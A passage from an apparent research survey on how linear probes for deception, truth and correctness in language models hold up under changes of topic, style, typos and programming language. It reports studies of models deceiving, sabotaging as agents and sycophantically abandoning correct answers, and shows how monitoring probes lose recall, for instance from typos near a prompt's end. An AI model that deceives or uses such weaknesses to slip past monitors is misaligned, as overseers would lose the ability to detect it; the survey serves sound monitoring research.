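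The specialised probes also overlap. Six of them, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, gave scores that correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. On synthetic datasets with a known kind of deception, the matching probe ranked among the top three for only eight of the 16 kinds. Natarajan and colleagues accept that part of what their probes detect may be an intention to deceive that is common to different kinds of deception.

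Two further results suggest that different kinds of deception partly share a representation. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports that the directions for instructed and uninstructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for made-up statements and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 expected for unrelated directions. Probes trained on uninstructed deception had an AUC of 0.999 on instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.918 on uninstructed deception. The same language model wrote the scenarios for both, so similar writing may account for some of this overlap. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one family of models can detect deception in other families, even when the prompts elicit the lie in a different way.

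Varied training data have helped in several cases, as the first explanation predicts. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes on Gemma 3 models were almost perfect on clean data but collapsed when the writing style changed. Training on several styles restored an average AUC of about 0.98 on styles the probes had not seen, though a new style is a smaller change than a new kind of deception. In the same paper, probes restricted to one dimension reached an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while using five or more dimensions recovered the signal.

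*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) went much further, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of falsehoods. Its best probe reached an AUC of 0.987 at detecting sabotage by AI agents, a task quite unlike most of the training data. Performance improved with more training examples, but the team added examples from all 28 families at once, so the result doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The probe was also a small transformer that read six layers, and the team asked the model a question about unrequested actions after each step. The result is encouraging for monitoring, but it doesn't show that one linear direction is enough.

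Another approach finds a direction without using the datasets' examples of lying. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had a model play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character and trained probes on the first three principal components of these averages. On Llama-3.2-3B, this improved transfer between most pairs of datasets.

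Al Zami and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-3.3-70B, where the three components had an average transfer AUC of 0.639, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes. The difference of means between the deceptive and honest characters scored 0.832, and adding ten more characters raised this to 0.916. But on Qwen2.5-72B, the version with the added characters scored 0.453, compared with 0.559 for ordinary probes.

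Their experiments also include a small test of whether more varied training data helps. On Llama, probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the others, while probes trained on five datasets together averaged 0.850 on the one left out. This suggests that different kinds of deception partly share a direction that probes trained on narrow data fail to find, although the larger training set may also have helped. A clearer test would increase the number of kinds of deception in training while keeping the number of examples fixed, and always test on a kind that was left out.

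## Truth and correctness probes under changes of topic, wording and spelling

A truth probe has a simpler target than a deception probe, because whether a statement is true doesn't depend on intent. Researchers trained the first truth probes on labelled statements, but Burns and colleagues soon published a way to find a truth direction without labels, by searching for one that gives a claim and its negation opposite scores. According to Ying and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, such as "Lyon is not in Spain".

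Bürger and colleagues (2024) used two directions to explain why probes trained on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones. The first direction separates true statements from false ones whether or not they are negated. The second also separates them, but its sign flips under negation. Suppose true affirmative statements have the values 1 and 2 on these directions, and false ones have −1 and −2. A difference-of-means probe trained only on these statements gives the directions weights of 2 and 4. A true negated statement has the values 1 and −2, so it scores −6, while a false one scores 6. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements reduces the second weight to zero, so the probe uses only the first direction, which works for both.

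Negation doesn't always cause this much trouble. *How well do truth probes generalise?* compares eight ways of finding a truth direction in Llama-2-13b-chat, using 18 datasets. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes kept more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the new dataset. The best single probe, a difference of means, kept 93% of that accuracy, while LDA transferred worst. The 80% threshold is less impressive than it sounds, because if the best probe is 90% accurate, guessing on a yes-or-no task keeps 56% of its accuracy. One of the researchers behind *The Geometry of Truth* commented on these results that probes on the larger Llama-2-70B often did transfer to negated statements.

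### Separating correctness from the look of an answer

A model's correct answers to trivia questions may differ from its wrong ones in length or phrasing. A probe trained on the labels "correct" and "incorrect" can learn those differences, which may not hold for other questions. To avoid this, Bhandari and colleagues appended "True" or "False" to each answer and used the label 1 when the added word correctly described the answer. They trained on equal numbers of the four combinations of answer (correct or wrong) and added word.

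Suppose 80% of long answers are correct but only 20% of short ones:

| | Answer is correct | Label is 1 after "True" | Label is 1 after "False" | Label is 1 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 80% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Short answers | 20% | 20% | 80% | 50% |

Length alone no longer predicts the label, and neither does the appended word, but the two together still do. A probe that predicts a match for long answers with "True" and short answers with "False" would be right 80% of the time. The main results come from a neural network, which could learn this shortcut.

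Bhandari and colleagues trained the network on TriviaQA only and tested it on two other question sets, HaluEval and PopQA. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on ordinary correct-or-incorrect labels. These are the AUCs:

| Model | Test questions | Four-class training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| | HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| | PopQA | 0.65 | 0.54 |
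| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| | HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| | HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Four-class training did better than ordinary training in five of the six tests on new questions, by an average of 0.05 over all six. If ordinary training relies on confounders, it should do better than four-class training on TriviaQA and worse elsewhere. Gemma and Llama show this pattern. Qwen doesn't, because its ordinary probe was much worse than its four-class probe on TriviaQA, so its HaluEval result is weak evidence about confounders.

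The two kinds of probe also used different tokens, the last token of the answer for the ordinary probe and the appended word for the four-class probe. The appended word may prompt the model to assess the answer, much as the questions in Tillman and Mossing's prompted probes do. Training an ordinary probe at the appended word would separate the effect of the token from that of the kind of probe, but Bhandari and colleagues haven't tried this. A separate problem with PopQA is that the models often asked for clarification about obscure people and things, and the automatic grading counted these replies as wrong answers.

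Another experiment with Gemma shows that a probe can still do well on familiar data after it has become worse at transferring. The team reduced the activations from 2,304 dimensions to the 64 leading directions in the TriviaQA data and retrained the network. It kept 85% of its advantage over guessing on TriviaQA and 95% on HaluEval, but only 56% on PopQA. With 16 directions, it kept 72% on TriviaQA, but its PopQA result was no longer distinguishable from chance.

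### A better way to compare two probe directions

To find out whether two datasets share a truth direction, researchers often train a probe on each and compare the two directions by their cosine similarity:

cos(w_A, w_B) = (w_A·w_B) / (‖w_A‖ ‖w_B‖)

This is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Some researchers have treated values near zero as evidence that a model has a separate notion of truth for each task. Ying and colleagues argue that plain cosine similarity is misleading, because it gives equal importance to directions in which activations hardly vary. They weight it by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

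cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √( (w_AᵀΣw_A)(w_BᵀΣw_B) )

The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the expression is the correlation between their scores. Two probes are similar by this measure if they score the test examples similarly, even if their weights differ.

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 1, and compare a probe with weights (1, 3) to two others:

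| Other probe | Plain cosine | Weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −3) | (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.80 | (100 − 9) / 109 = 0.83 |
| (−1, 3) | (−1 + 9) / 10 = 0.80 | (−100 + 9) / 109 = −0.83 |

The second number dominates the plain cosine because it has larger weights, even though it barely affects the scores. As a result, the plain cosine gets both comparisons backwards.

In Llama-3.3-70B, almost all the variation in the test activations lay in fewer than 200 of 8,192 dimensions. The plain cosine between probes was near zero for most pairs of datasets, even for probes that transferred almost perfectly. For example, a probe trained on statements true by definition had an AUC of 0.99 on empirical facts. Across all pairs, a linear fit predicting transfer AUC had an R² of 0.98 with the weighted cosine and 0.56 with the plain cosine. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, R² was at least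 0.957 for the weighted cosine and at most 0.553 for the plain one.

A close fit is expected when the second probe separates its own data almost perfectly, as these probes did. Its scores are then nearly equivalent to the labels, so any probe whose scores correlate with them must also rank the examples well. An operator can't use the measure to anticipate problems with a new kind of data, because it requires a probe trained on labelled examples of that data, and with those labels the operator could measure the first probe's AUC directly. The measure is mainly useful for explaining failures and for showing that a plain cosine near zero is poor evidence against a shared truth direction.

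The study also distinguishes a change of topic from a change of situation. Probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They mostly failed on sycophantic answers, in which the model abandoned its original answer to a science question after a user who claimed expertise preferred another. Probes trained on the first four topics had an AUC of 0.62 on these answers in the 70B chat model, but 0.74 in the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. Qwen models showed the same difference only when the probes had a stronger L2 penalty.

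### Medical questions in four writing styles

For *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, a team at Amsterdam UMC changed the writing style of medical questions and answers while keeping the facts the same. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, and paired each with its correct answer and one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in the style of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and a casual internet post. A question about the causes of right-sided heart failure became "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" in the clinical note style.

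The researchers asked four language models with two to eight billion parameters whether each answer was medically correct, and trained a logistic regression on the activation at the end of that question. They used the textbook versions of 400 facts for training and tested on the other 100 in all four styles:

| Style | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.780 |
| Patient | 0.728 |
| Casual post | 0.696 |
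| Clinical note | 0.631 |

The average loss of 0.095 is optimistic because the team used the test results to pick the best layer for each model and style. When they picked the layer from textbook questions alone, as someone with no other data would have to, the loss was 0.160. Thresholds transferred even worse. For Llama-3-8B, the most accurate cutoff on the probe's probability was 0.64 for textbook questions, 0.97 for patients' questions and 0.04 for casual posts.

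Seven of the 32 highly confident errors that the team examined in Llama involved correct answers with a negation. In one, the probe gave a score of 0.000 to the correct statement that bromocriptine was not the likely cause of a patient's symptoms.

After training on shuffled labels, the probes' average AUC was about 0.49, which rules out a flaw that would produce high scores without informative labels. This test can't rule out a confounder, because shuffling the labels also breaks their link to the confounder. Length was a confounder here, since Claude tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones. Word count alone gave an AUC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten texts. When the team trained and tested the probes on the original exam answers, where word count was nearly useless, their average AUC was only 0.653.

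This complicates the study's main conclusion, that a new exam harms the probe's performance more than a new style. The textbook probe's AUC fell to 0.65 on medical questions from MMLU and to 0.56 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions. But its training texts had the length cue, while MedMCQA's original answers did not. A probe trained on MedQA's original answers did no better on MedQA itself than the textbook probe did on MMLU. The AUC on MedMCQA stayed at 0.56 when Claude rewrote 100 questions as longer patient cases without changing the answers, but rose to 0.73 when it rewrote the answers too. The team attribute the poor transfer to how MedMCQA's wrong answers were written, but the missing length cue could account for much of it.

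The probes detected more than answer length. The team also tested them on 84 questions that real patients had posted online, where the correct and wrong answers were almost equal in length. The AUC was 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.68 for Llama-3-8B, but only 0.61 and 0.54 for the two smaller Gemma models.

### Ordinary typos

Spelling errors change a text less than a new style does, but they can greatly affect a probe that reads only one token. *Latent Undertow* tests this on probes for malicious prompts, not for truth. Researchers at the company Zenity trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the last token of the user's message, using 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets. They then added an average of 3.3 small typing errors near the end of each test message, such as a character from a neighbouring key or a full stop instead of a question mark.

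The AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Resetting the threshold couldn't restore this recall at the same false positive rate, because some malicious prompts now scored below too many harmless ones.

The position of a typo matters because its effect is local. A typo turned the activation at the misspelled token by 43 to 56 degrees on average. Within about ten tokens, the change had shrunk to less than 15% of that. A probe that reads the last token is therefore most vulnerable to errors at the end of the message. Pooling over more tokens almost removed the problem:

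| Probe | Recall lost, errors near the end | Recall lost, typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 12.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | 0.9 points | 4.5 points |
| Neural network, mean of all tokens | 0.3 points | 16.8 points |
| Attention | 0.5 points | 3.8 points |
| MultiMax | 0.5 points | 3.9 points |

Averaging over the whole message reduces the effect of a few errors, but not of errors that occur throughout. Attention and MultiMax probes can give more influence to the tokens that still carry a clear signal.

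The researchers also found a fix for probes that read a single token. They appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the message and read the activation at the end of that text, where the effect of the typos had faded. A probe retrained at that position lost only 0.6 points of recall. The system then discards the added text, so it doesn't affect the model's reply.

### Programs in another language

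In code, the wording can change completely while the task stays the same. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write up to ten programs for each problem and then judge each one with a single "Yes" or "No". The researchers tried to predict whether a program passes its tests and whether the model's verdict on it is right. They trained on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested on different problems in the other two.

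One of their methods looks for the part of the activation that controls the verdict. It copies six dimensions of the activation from one program's run into another's, and learns which six make the second run produce the first run's verdict. A logistic regression then uses only those six numbers. These are the average AUCs in the training language and in a new one:

| Predictor | Program passes: same language | New language | Verdict is right: same language | New language |
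|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder: model's stated probability | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.644 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-Coder: ordinary probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.761 | 0.668 |
| Qwen3-Coder: six-dimensional probe | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.758 | 0.728 |
| gpt-oss: model's stated probability | 0.696 | 0.691 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| gpt-oss: ordinary probe | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| gpt-oss: six-dimensional probe | 0.846 | 0.666 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

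The six-dimensional probe transferred best for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts. Random sets of six dimensions did far worse, so its small size wasn't the reason. The probe had no advantage for gpt-oss.

Much of the signal that remained came from differences between problems rather than between programs for the same problem. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of two problems, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A probe that gives every attempt at the easy problem one high score and every attempt at the hard problem one low score has an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 programs, even though it can't tell correct programs from incorrect ones for either problem.

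Campos and colleagues controlled for differences between problems by comparing only programs written for the same problem. In this comparison, every method's AUC for program correctness fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 in a new language. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe on the activation from before the model wrote any code did as well in the training language as one on the finished program (0.891 and 0.886). Such a probe can help decide which problems need testing, but is little help in choosing between two attempts at the same problem. The medical tests avoid this issue because every question comes with one correct and one wrong answer.

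Changing the benchmark hurt the prediction of verdicts much more than the prediction of program correctness. The researchers trained Qwen3-Coder probes on competition problems from LiveCodeBench and tested them on BigCodeBench, which has more practical tasks. For program correctness, the AUC was 0.656, close to the 0.688 of a probe trained on BigCodeBench itself. For verdicts, the AUC was 0.480, no better than guessing, compared with 0.639 for a probe trained on BigCodeBench.

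### Which changes did the most harm

These losses are comparable in that someone could have chosen each probe's layer without data from the new setting:

| What changed | What the probe detected | Loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A few typos | Malicious prompts | 0.01 |
| Medical specialty | Correct medical answers | 0.03 |
| Programming language | Correct programs | 0.09 and 0.17 |
| Exam, MedQA to MMLU | Correct medical answers | 0.12 |
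| Writing style | Correct medical answers | 0.16 |
| Exam, MedQA to MedMCQA | Correct medical answers | 0.21 |
| Source of the prompts | Malicious prompts | 0.08 to 0.19 |

The last row comes from *Latent Undertow*, which left out each of the 29 datasets in turn and tested five kinds of probe on it. Changing the source hurt the probes far more than typos did, even though typos had lowered the last-token probe's recall by 12 points. A change of topic alone did little harm in both the medical study and Ying and colleagues' study. New sources did more harm, probably because they change several things at once, including how people wrote the wrong or malicious examples.

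More varied training data helped most when it included the kind of change the probe was tested on. Training on randomly misspelled prompts reduced the loss of recall from 12.0 points to 3.7. Training on all four medical styles raised the AUC on the three non-textbook styles by 0.06 on average at a fixed layer. However, with the best layer for each style, a probe trained only on patients' questions did about as well across the four styles (0.728 against 0.729), so the variety itself may have added little.

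The choice of layer mattered about as much. When the medical team chose the layer for each model by its average performance over all four styles, performance fell by 0.080 when the style changed, compared with 0.160 when they chose the layer on textbook questions. Part of this improvement is luck, because they chose the layer using the test questions, but a few labelled examples in other styles may be worth collecting just to choose the layer.

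Neural network probes gave mixed results. On the medical questions, one raised the AUC by 0.04 on average, but the difference was within the margin of error in 15 of 16 comparisons. At the last token, a neural network was as vulnerable to typos as the linear probe. Bhandari and colleagues' network beat all their linear probes in five of six tests on new questions, but their labels give a network an advantage. In the sixth test, which used Qwen on PopQA, the difference of means reached 0.67 and the network 0.57. The difference of means also beat logistic regression on clinical notes for all four medical models, by 0.07 on average.

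Asking the model directly was often as robust as any probe. On the medical questions, the model's own probability of "Yes" matched the probe for the two larger models, and its score fell less when the style changed (by 0.063, against 0.095 for the probe). For code, its score fell by at most 0.006 in a new language, a small enough drop that, for gpt-oss, it matched the trained probe on program correctness.
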